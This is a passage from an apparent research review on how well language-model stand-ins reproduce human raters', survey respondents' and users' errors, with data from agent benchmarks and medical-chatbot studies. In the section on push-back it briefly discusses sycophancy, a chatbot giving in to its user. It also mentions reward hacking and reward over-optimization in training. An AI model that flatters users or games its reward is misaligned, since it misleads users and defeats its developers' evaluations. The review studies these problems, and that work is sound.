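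Other tests had similar results. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that persona prompting failed for some groups, such as people over 50, and that in several cases the resulting confidence intervals never contained the group's true value. Movva and colleagues gave GPT-4 the simpler task of predicting which of two racial groups had found a DICES conversation more unsafe. Its answers barely correlated with the real differences.

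Better knowledge of groups would solve only part of the problem. Movva and colleagues found that agreement with GPT-4 often varied as much among raters of the same race and gender as among raters in general. Longer descriptions may not help, since *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) finds that adding attributes can lower a model's agreement with people. In the earlier example, 40% of the first group did not object, and an agent that returns the group's majority view will not represent them.

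### Which objections to keep

A team is better off missing some objections, such as those from raters who mistakenly judged the user instead of the reply. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes another mistake. People who had filed a conversation under one category, such as financial harm, failed to also mark it as non-violent crime, although both could apply. Models that checked each definition separately avoided this. But the Millennials who disliked the reply to the flat-Earth user may have read everything carefully and thought the chatbot should have corrected the claim.

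The design of a task can turn occasional misclicks into many false objections. In DICES, a rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered "Yes" to any of 16 questions. A rater who accidentally clicked "Yes" on 2% of questions would call 28% of entirely harmless conversations unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶). This is close to the 30% in the panel example, but these objections carry no information about the replies.

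Data on fatigue and nonresponse help to separate careless objections from sincere ones, because carelessness depends on the rater's state and a sincere objection depends mainly on the reply. If the order of the conversations is random, a team can compare how often raters object to the same reply early and late in the session. If the rate stays at 30%, that suggests tiredness has little effect. A rise from 10% to 30% suggests that many of the late objections are slips, while a fall from 30% to 20% suggests that tired raters are marking "No" without reading. Time per conversation also helps. The DICES median was 120 seconds, and Aroyo and colleagues counted how often each rater took less than half, a third or a quarter of that.

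"Unsure" answers are useful in the same way. A rater who marks "Unsure" on a doubtful medical claim and "No" on small talk is distinguishing between replies, so their "Yes" deserves some weight. If a rater instead marks "Unsure" more often late in the session, whatever the reply, their late objections deserve less weight.

These checks don't detect raters who misread the task. The team can look for them by giving a random half of the raters clearer instructions to judge only the last reply. Objections that disappear probably came from misreading, and the rest are more likely to reflect what people find unacceptable.

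Persona agents that start afresh for each reply show no signs of fatigue. When such an agent objects, the team can't use the objection's position in the session or the response time to tell whether it imitates a real opinion or a human slip. The team needs ratings from people to find out.

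## Simulated users in user studies and agent tests

Unlike a simulated rater, a simulated user affects the conversation being tested. If it never leaves out an order number and never accepts a wrong answer, the test can't show how the AI system handles people who do.

### How an agent benchmark works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of customer-service agents, which are language models that can talk to a company's customers and look up and change its records. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants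 to know how much each would save. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing the shop's database. The simulated customer sees only the agent's messages. The two talk until the customer sends a stop signal, and a program then compares the database with the correct final state. In this task, the agent succeeds if the return of the water bottle is the only change and the agent's messages included the amounts 54.04 and 41.64, regardless of what else either of them said.

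This kind of scoring requires each task to have a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran the tasks repeatedly and reworded the instructions until they found no more ambiguity. The simulated customer's goals are therefore clearer than those of many real customers. It can still make mistakes, as when it accepted the agent's recommendation of a lamp without checking the lamp's features. Yao and colleagues suggest that such lapses could be realistic, since real users also vary in skill and knowledge. Testing this would require giving people the same tasks.

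### Success rates with people and with simulators

Two studies did this. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most demographic groups. Each person did four of 18 shop tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, divided all 165 tasks among 451 Americans, with three people doing each task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran the same tasks with 31 models as the customer.

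In the larger study, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of conversations. The true gap may be wider, because Zhou and colleagues used a model to screen out participants who hadn't followed the instructions or had answered the closing survey carelessly. Real shops have careless customers too, and agents probably do worse with them.

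Seshadri and colleagues found a smaller overall gap between simulated and human success rates, but larger gaps within groups of tasks. They first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from none to five, so the simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was 50%. With American participants as customers, it was 45.2%. But the success rate with these participants was 30.8% on the tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39.0% on those that had succeeded in three of the five, a simulated rate of 60%. The gaps at the six levels averaged 15.1 points in size, about three times the overall gap, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out in the overall rate.

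Some of the gap on the hardest tasks could be luck. If simulated users complete a task 20% of the time, they will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵), and choosing tasks with no successes favours such cases. Selection is less likely to explain the 21-point shortfall on the tasks with three successes, though that level had only three tasks and 15 simulated runs.

An agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so two teams testing the same agent with different simulators could report results about 9 points apart. Seshadri and colleagues note that the newer model may have seen the benchmark during training.

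A single simulated success rate also can't be accurate for every group of users. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for White Americans who spoke Standard American English, but on 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. Dialect and race coincided in the sample, so their effects can't be separated. For young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success rates ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, with no statistically significant differences between countries.

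### Cooperation and information given up front

In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't say which order it was. The human took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote polite full sentences and finished in three turns.

This contrast was typical. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, and GPT-4o did so in 1%. People used words such as "please" or "thanks" in 15.3% of turns, and GPT-4o did so in 49.0%. On a subset of 50 tasks, people wrote 32% of their words in the first two turns, and GPT-5-mini wrote 43%. This share also rises when a conversation is shorter, so it may exaggerate how much more the simulator revealed at the start. Zhou and colleagues conclude that most simulators give agents an "easy mode",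 with fewer of the gaps and ambiguities that make customer service hard.

The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They judged the user alone responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of the simulated ones, and the agent alone responsible for 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. A team that looked only at simulated failures would spend its time fixing the agent's mistakes and could overlook how badly the agent handles confused customers.

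### Push-back

People also seem more willing than simulators to object. In an airline task, the agent couldn't find the trip the customer meant. The human participant refused the changes it proposed and twice wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a reservation that the agent had just said was for a different trip. However, Zhou and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a pattern they measured by counting words in all turns. They did not check how people and simulators responded to particular mistakes by the agent.

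*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested reactions more directly and with newer models. It took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a view the user had stated, and compared the user's actual next message with the one a simulator wrote at the same point. People who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, acting as the simulator, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

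So Luna was not too agreeable, but it objected for different reasons than people did. When another model judged the assistant's position to be wrong, Luna disputed it 49% of the time after a challenge and 58% after an endorsement. When the position was right, the figures were 21% and 16%. Correctness changed people's rates by only about 5 points. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, but Luna, playing that user, showed hyper-accuracy by refuting it.

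By contrast, the simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as people did, but pushed back far more often. Sonnet pushed back after half of all challenges. The exact rates are uncertain because models did all the labelling in this study, and the main judge of correctness came from the same developer as Luna.

The difference matters for tests of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to give in to its user. If simulated users object mainly when the chatbot is wrong, giving in is more often the right response than it would be with people. A chatbot that gives in to every user will then look better than it should.

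### Ratings of the agent

Some evaluations also ask the simulated user to rate the agent. Zhou and colleagues had people fill in a survey after their conversations, then had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. The model rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. Its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale's range, but it was slightly less likely than people to consider the task completed.

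The benchmark's automatic score doesn't measure satisfaction either. People considered 70.6% of the conversations it scored as failures to be successful, and a third of those it scored as successes to be failures or only partial successes. The score may still be correct in these cases, since a customer may be satisfied with a refund that the shop's policy forbids.

To summarise the differences, Zhou and colleagues averaged their comparisons of behaviour, success rates and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. A more capable model was not reliably more realistic. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.7. Telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back made it less polite, as intended, but it became too uncertain,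 and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. (A later section covers models trained to imitate users.)

### People who ask a chatbot about symptoms

Mistakes by users are more serious when the conversation is about their health. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use at home, usually a web search.

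When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when working alone, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with people. In a sample of 30 conversations across the three models, 16 began with only part of the information needed, and in nine of these the user never supplied more. The second loss came after the model replied, when people often left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models contributed to this by suggesting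 an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, so people had to work out which ones to believe.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They told it in the prompt that it had no medical knowledge and should use everyday language. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, doing better than people on both. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

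The simulation also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find hard. For choosing an action, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two scores, although the estimates are imprecise because each chatbot had only ten scenarios.

Simulated patients who nearly always reach the same result are unlikely to reveal dangerous inconsistencies in a chatbot's advice. For example, two human participants sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The three chatbots date from 2024 and newer ones have more medical knowledge, but these already had enough to do far better than their users did.

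### Survey errors in a conversation

The participants' mistakes resemble those of survey respondents. None of the studies measured effort or attention, so the comparison is based only on what people did, without evidence of why they did it.

Leaving out symptoms looks like incomplete retrieval, but Bean and colleagues' participants had the symptoms in front of them, so the problem was more selection than memory. Starting a chat is like answering an open question, because nothing tells the user what to include. In the household surveys in Liberia and Malawi, tired people left out much more when answering open questions than when the interviewer read out a list. If patients are similar, a chatbot should get more information by asking about specific symptoms. But a simulated patient that gives every symptom in its first message would show no benefit from these questions, and a developer who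 relied on it might remove them.

Ending a conversation early is the equivalent of choosing the first acceptable answer in a survey or quitting the survey partway through. A person may leave because the first diagnosis sounds plausible or because the agent has asked too many questions. Simulated users don't have these reasons to leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) used 2,790 real sales conversations with known purchase outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. The simulated customers never walked away, so an agent tested on them can ask too many questions without losing a sale.

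Misreading is a failure of comprehension, as when a customer misunderstands the agent's summary and confirms the wrong exchange. The customer service studies probably don't measure its frequency well, because their participants were playing a role and could misread the instructions describing what they wanted. Real customers don't need such instructions, so some of the 62.2% of failures that Seshadri and colleagues attributed to human users may be a product of the experiment. But real customers may also have a less definite idea of what they want than the instructions gave participants.

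### Which way the bias runs

Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time when the user gives full information at once, and 50% of the time otherwise. If 90% of simulated users but only 50% of people give full information at once, the success rates are

- 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77% with simulated users, and
- 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% with people.

The benchmark overstates the agent's success by 12 points. In general, the bias from one kind of behaviour is

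(s − h)(p₁ − p₀),

where s and h are the shares of simulated users and people who behave that way, and p₁ and p₀ are the agent's success rates with and without the behaviour. Here it is 0.4 × 30 points.

The bias is positive in this example because simulated users do more of something that helps the agent. It becomes negative if they do less of something that helps. On a harder task, the agent's first proposal might usually be wrong, so the agent succeeds 80% of the time if the user objects and 10% of the time otherwise. If 30% of people object but only 5% of simulated users do, the agent succeeds 31% of the time with people and 13.5% with simulated users, so the benchmark understates the agent's success rate by 17.5 points. If half the tasks were of each kind, the overall bias would be less than 3 points, and the benchmark would look accurate despite large errors on both kinds.

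Seshadri and colleagues found this mixture of overestimates and underestimates but did not establish that push-back caused it. They did measure one cause. The agent omitted required information, or got it wrong, in 31.4% of simulated conversations but in only 12% to 24% of conversations with people, depending on the group. These errors lower the simulated success rate, while the simulated users' clearer instructions presumably raise it, so a team can't correct a benchmark by subtracting a fixed number of points from every result.

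The bias can also change which of two agents looks better. Suppose a second agent asks good questions and succeeds 75% of the time with full information and 70% without it. It scores 74.5% with the simulated users from the first example, below the first agent's 77%, but 72.5% with people, well above the first agent's 65%. Choosing the most lifelike simulator may not prevent such mistakes. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared six simulators on 351 real work sessions. The simulator that behaved most like the users was not the one that came closest to a reference ranking of the agents.

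## Attempts to give stand-ins human-like error

The easiest way to make a stand-in err is to randomly change some of its answers. This can reproduce the amount of human error, but the mistakes fall on different items than people's do. More ambitious methods change the information the model is given about the person, or train it on human-written text.

### Flipping labels at random

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human raters with 13 simulated ones to study chatbot training without paying for human feedback each time. In this kind of training, raters choose the better of two replies, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to score well with the reward model. Dubois and colleagues built the simulated raters from several OpenAI models and differently worded prompts. For training, they also flipped 25% of the simulated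 preferences at random.

Without the flips, the simulated raters agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of the pairs, about as often as another person did (66%). A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as well but was too consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source, and found rates of 35% for people, 10% for the GPT-4 prompt, 26% for the 13 simulated raters and 43% for the same raters with the flips.

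The added variability changed the result of the training. With human feedback, chatbots improved up to a point and then got worse, even as their reward-model scores kept rising. The 13 raters with flips reproduced this decline, but the single GPT-4 prompt did not, so a team relying on that prompt would have trained its chatbot for too long. The noisy simulation also ranked 11 systems almost exactly as human feedback did. The correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 when limited to the systems that Dubois and colleagues had trained themselves.

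However, adding noise to the simulated preferences made them less effective for training. People preferred the chatbot trained on noisy preferences to a reference model 43% of the time, no more often than before this training (44%). The figure was 50% after training on the consistent GPT-4 preferences and 55% after training on human preferences. Noise is therefore useful for testing how a training method will perform with human raters, but a team should leave it out when it wants the best chatbot.

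Researchers still use random noise. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adds 15% label noise to test its training method and cites several earlier studies that did something similar. Every method it compares did worse with the noise, but its own still outperformed the others.

### Same error rate, different verdicts

A random flip takes no account of the replies being compared. If a share p of raters prefers the first reply, flipping a share f of the labels changes p to

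p′ = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − 2f)p.

With f = 0.25, a pair on which all raters agree becomes a 75/25 split, while an evenly split pair stays at 50/50. The flips therefore add the most disagreement where people agree most. They also don't change which answer the majority favors, so a large enough panel gives the same verdicts as it would without noise.

People's mistakes don't cancel out so reliably. If five raters each err independently on 20% of items, the majority is wrong with probability

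10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ = 5.8%.

If all five raters err on the same hard fifth of the items, the majority is wrong on 20% of items. Real panels probably fall in between, as in the middle row of this table. The average rater is wrong 20% of the time in every row.

| Where raters err | Majority wrong, 5 raters | Majority wrong, 25 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time on every item | 5.8% | under 0.1% |
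| 60% of the time on a hard fifth, 10% on the rest | 14.3% | 16.9% |
| Always on the same hard fifth | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, a larger panel does worse because most raters get the hard items wrong, so adding votes makes a wrong majority more likely. A team that tested panel sizes on stand-ins with independent errors would conclude that hiring 20 more raters solves the problem.

Using several models doesn't make their errors independent either. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models from four families simulate answers to 60 survey questions in 12 countries. Fifty-eight percent of the variance in their errors was common to all six. The models in a mixed panel therefore share errors, but these are departures from what people answered, so they won't reproduce the mistakes people share.

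### What realistic error depends on

The item response formula for test questions covers two of the causes of human error, the difficulty of the item and the ability of the person. It assumes that the person is trying. To allow for raters who aren't, let P be the probability that an attentive rater judges an item correctly, c the probability that the rater takes a shortcut instead, and g the probability that the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Then

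P(error) = (1 − c)(1 − P) + c·g.

P rises with ability and falls with difficulty. c rises as motivation falls and, if raters tire, for items later in the session. According to satisficing theory, c also rises with difficulty and falls with ability. g depends on the item and the shortcut the rater takes.

Suppose an attentive safety rater is wrong about 10% of replies, and the shortcut is to mark "safe" without reading. This is always wrong for an unsafe reply (g = 1) and always right for a harmless one (g = 0). If the rater takes the shortcut 5% of the time early in the session and 30% of the time late, the error rates are:

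| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 14.5% | 37% |
| Harmless replies | 9.5% | 7% |
| All replies, if a fifth are unsafe | 10.5% | 13% |

Fatigue raises the rater's overall error rate by only 2.5 points and makes the rater more accurate on harmless replies, but it more than doubles the share of unsafe replies the rater misses. A stand-in with 13% random error would have the same overall error rate as the tired rater but miss about a third as many unsafe replies. The formula doesn't cover raters who misread the instructions.

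Some recent simulations tie errors to particular items. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) trains an AI agent in an environment with "traps" that look rewarding but aren't, and uses three simulated annotators. One is steady and accurate, one consistently rates the traps too highly, and one rates them erratically to represent unreliable criteria or fatigue. The second annotator is a reasonable model of systematic error, but the third is a poor model of fatigue because its errors depend on what it is rating, not on how long it has been rating.

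*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which studies training on problems with checkable answers, notes that real-world noise is often not purely random. It uses both random labels and wrong answers that a language model produced. The model's errors are probably concentrated on problems that are hard for it, and the studies of simulated students showed that these are often not the problems people find hard.

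### More information about the person

A longer description could help a stand-in match a person's ability, since it can include evidence of what the person knows. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults for a two-hour interview with an AI interviewer, followed by surveys, five economic games and five experiments. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 plays each person using one of five inputs: demographics, a short self-description, survey answers, the interview transcript, or both the survey answers and the transcript. The input never includes the answer the model has to predict.

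On the General Social Survey, the demographic agents gave the person's own answer 60.4% of the time, hardly better than always choosing the most common answer (59.3%). Agents that combined surveys and interviews did so 72.8% of the time. People who took the survey again two weeks later repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time.

Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions in the simulated sample as a whole. Compared with demographics alone, the combined self-reports closed a median of 53.5% of the gap to the human data. An open model, Qwen3.5-27B, closed 69% after fine-tuning on other participants' self-reports and answers. Four of the eight measures show how uneven the improvement was:

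| Measure | Demographics | Surveys and interviews | Fine-tuned model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Typical correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Hyper-rationality in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.013 |

The last row shows how far the average choice in each game is from the human average, counting only differences in the direction that earns the player more. Neither method measurably reduced this distance. In a game where players can pay into a shared pot, people contributed 74% of their money and the agents with combined self-reports contributed 56%. The model contributed 50% when given no description of a person, so it may have been staying close to its default rather than calculating its profit. In another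 game, sending all the money to a partner would have earned the most, but the agents sent less than people did. When Park and colleagues counted deviations in both directions, the combined self-reports closed 42% of the gap, with nearly all of the improvement in the prisoner's dilemma.

The agents were also more consistent than people. When Park and colleagues ran the combined simulation twice for 200 people, it repeated 95% of its survey answers and 91% of its answers to a personality questionnaire. The people repeated 80% and 58% when asked again two weeks later. People had more time to change their minds, but few of these attitudes should change in two weeks. Adding random noise would be sensible here, because the retest shows roughly how much each kind of answer needs.

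Fine-tuning had costs of its own. The model learned from about 840 other people's answers to the very questions it had to predict, which a team with a new question wouldn't have. In the games it gave nearly everyone the same choice. Its median effect size of 1.0 hides one experiment in which it predicted no effect and another in which it doubled the real one. (Three members of the team founded a company that develops simulations of people, after the original data collection and analysis.)

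In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) tested longer descriptions on a question with a correct answer, namely how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest. They used a European survey of people over 50 and a smaller model, Qwen3 14B. Some agents received seven demographic facts about a survey respondent. "Survey-anchored" agents also received that person's answers to about 175 other questions.

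Nearly all the demographic agents gave the correct answer, €2,420. The survey-anchored agents made more mistakes, including a common human one, ignoring interest on the first year's interest, but they were still too accurate and never answered "don't know". To match the human distribution, 58% of the demographic agents' answers would have had to change, compared with 37% of the survey-anchored agents' answers. For a conventional statistical model trained on other people's answers to the question, the figure was 23%. The prompt still included related questions, so some agents may have seen evidence of the person's other mistakes.

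On average across 15 questions, the share of answers that would have had to change fell from 42% to 28%. The survey-anchored agents still missed extreme answers. For example, they gave pessimists too high a chance of reaching old age and optimists too low a chance.

Garzón and colleagues also repeated an American study of how financial knowledge, attitude to risk and concern for the future combine to predict retirement saving. Only the survey-anchored agents reproduced the original three-way interaction, at about half its strength. The extra information made these agents more varied, but they still reversed the sign of one two-way interaction and produced another that the original study had not found.

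### Instructions and examples

Telling a model to be less perfect is much easier. The simulator prompt in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) says that users make typos and "tend to be lazy because typing requires effort". It includes instructions to spread information over several turns and not to overdo any of this.

The warning is justified, since similar instructions made GPT-5-mini too uncertain when Zhou and colleagues tried them. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which hand-written instructions led to exaggerated behaviour that differed from model to model. An instruction that names a behaviour seldom specifies how often people do it, who does it or what triggers it. Typos also matter less than a missing order number, because a capable chatbot can usually understand misspelled text.

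Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that neither telling the models to avoid their known biases nor including real employees' answer sets in the prompt closed the gap with the human data, even though examples of human answers should supply some of the missing detail. The rewritten prompts in the vaccine study likewise improved individual predictions without reliably improving the distribution. The simulation of programming students was more successful, perhaps because its prompt listed specific human errors and how common each was.

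### Models trained on what users write

Chat models may follow such instructions poorly because their developers trained them to be good assistants. The 2026 paper with the prompt about lazy users compared a small Qwen3.5 model before and after this post-training, and the version without it was closer to real users on all three measures. This result is preliminary because the comparison covers one pair of models and one writing task.

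In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model with no prior assistant training to play the user. They summarised what the user wanted in each of about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT, then trained the model to predict the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. The model also learned to produce a marker where the user had stopped replying.

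The resulting model, UserLM-8b, was much better than GPT-4o at recognising the end of a conversation, even though GPT-4o was prompted to split up its requests, keep them short and make occasional typos. UserLM-8b was also better at playing a user who doesn't know the answer. In one test, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b.

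Naous and colleagues then had both models play users who needed help with 65 maths and programming tasks. The assistant scored 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. They consider the lower figure more realistic, but they didn't run these tasks with human users, so it could be too low. UserLM-8b revealed less of the necessary information than GPT-4o and often added demands, such as a particular name for a function.

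Phan and colleagues show that a harder test isn't always more realistic. They report that a GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real users, and 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading general-purpose models played the users. Two small Qwen3.5 models not trained to play users were too difficult, and the agent's success rates with them were about 15 and 16 points below its rate with real users. With simulators trained for the role, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with real users.

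The comparison may be flawed, because the human success rate of 63.6% is exactly what Zhou and colleagues measured with the older GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap for the general-purpose models comes from the agent's improvement.

Phan and colleagues trained their own simulator, MIMESIS, on human conversations and on users' reports of why they had sent a message and what they thought of the reply. They then rewarded it for showing 13 behaviours found in those reports, such as changing the requirements partway through or failing to answer a clarifying question. The reward depends on whether the behaviour appears at a suitable point, sounds natural and fits the task. A simulator could score well while showing the behaviour far more often than people do.

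The best evidence that training simulated users on human messages helps comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant against different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. The assistant trained against a role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained original, which is no clear improvement. The assistant trained against a model of real users' messages won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original and 57.3% of those with the role-play-trained assistant.

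Adding personas to the role-playing model helped, but the assistant trained against it still did worse than the one trained against the model of real users. On a separate benchmark with AI judges, the first beat the original assistant 61.3% of the time and the second 68.4%. A larger model of real users brought a clear further gain, but a larger role-playing model did not. These results show that models of real users are more useful for training assistants, but their mistakes could still differ from people's.

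Conversation logs also seldom record a user's education or how much the user cared about the answer, though realistic error depends on both. A model trained on these logs therefore learns a mixture of users and can't easily simulate a less able or less motivated one on request. Naous and colleagues leave simulators of specific groups to future research.

The logs also end when the user stops typing, so they include patients who describe their symptoms badly but not the later mistake Bean and colleagues observed, in which people saw a correct diagnosis and left it out of their final answer. Training a simulator to make that mistake requires asking real users what they concluded.

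## Testing a stand-in against human error and correcting its results

The random flips showed that making a stand-in less accurate doesn't make its mistakes humanlike. To find out whether they are, a team has to compare its stand-ins with people, which can take thousands of respondents. Some stand-ins fail much cheaper checks, so it makes sense to run those first.

### Checks that need little human data

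Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose two such checks. They had nine models rate how harmful 160 claims could be to particular groups, answering as a man, a woman or an average person. The first check tests whether the ratings are logically consistent. If men give a claim 2 out of 6 on average and women give it 4, the average for everyone must lie between 2 and 4. The second compares the gap between men and women with what subject experts would expect, which is no gap for "A circle is round" and a clear one for claims about abortion.

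No model passed both tests. Versions of GPT-3.5 tended to exaggerate gender gaps on uncontroversial topics, while most of the other models, including GPT-5-mini, understated them on divisive ones. Fine-tuning one model on human ratings made its gender gaps match expectations but made its averages less consistent. Some of the inconsistencies may be trivial. For example, a model fails if it predicts ratings of 4.0 for men, 4.1 for women and 4.2 for the average person. Still, a model that often fails by a wide margin does not justify paying for a large human study.

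Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, point out that a silicon sample can include the wrong people or give wrong answers for the right ones. Suppose half of a shop's customers are young, and 40% of young customers and 20% of older ones would buy a product, so 30% would buy it overall. A silicon sample that is 80% young, and whose young agents buy 50% of the time, predicts 44%. Reweighting it to half young lowers the prediction to 35%, but the shop needs human answers to detect the remaining 5-point error. Tigre and Souto therefore check whether the profiles overlap with the real customers, whether answers are right within each group and whether different models agree. Based on these checks, a team trusts the sample, corrects it or abandons it.

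But agreement between models is weak evidence. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 16 models estimate what percentage of a population would choose each answer to 961 survey questions. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

Other researchers look for the stage at which errors arise. Suchecki and Florès describe a framework by Sen and colleagues (2026) that adapts total survey error, the standard classification of errors in surveys, to the stages of designing a simulation. In a case study of voting in 2024, whether the persona included political attitudes had the strongest and most consistent effect of any design choice. *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), a task force report from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), uses the same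 classification and adds rules for disclosing how a survey used AI.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the idea to AI judges. On 141 safety items, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the ratings, and differences in how the judges treated particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. A team with a limited budget for such checks should therefore probably try several models before trying many wordings.

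What a team needs to check depends on how it will use the answers. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, distinguish between predicting individuals' answers, reproducing the distribution of answers and preserving the relationships a researcher wants to analyse. In European data on attitudes to AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted individuals' answers better than three other models, but some of the others came closer to the spread of human answers. To test whether relationships are preserved, a team can run the same analysis on people and stand-ins and see whether the results are similar. That analysis could estimate an order effect at each level of education, although D'Ecclesiis and colleagues studied attitudes, not response errors.

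### A test of error patterns

These published checks cover averages, spread, differences between groups and agreement between models. The procedure proposed below also checks for the error patterns known from survey research, but nobody has yet tried it as a whole.

The team first chooses perhaps 20 questions on which it expects people to make a known kind of error. It should write new questions, or at least reword existing ones, so that a model can't reproduce the published result from its training data. It should also include a few questions on which people show no effect, to catch errors that only the agents make, such as the digital twins' default effect on organ donation.

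Next, the team recruits people and builds one persona agent from each person's profile, leaving out the answers it wants to predict. For each person, it picks one version of each question at random, because someone who answered a second version would remember the first. An agent can answer every version if it starts afresh each time. To test for drift, though, the agents have to answer the whole questionnaire in one conversation, with the questions in random order.

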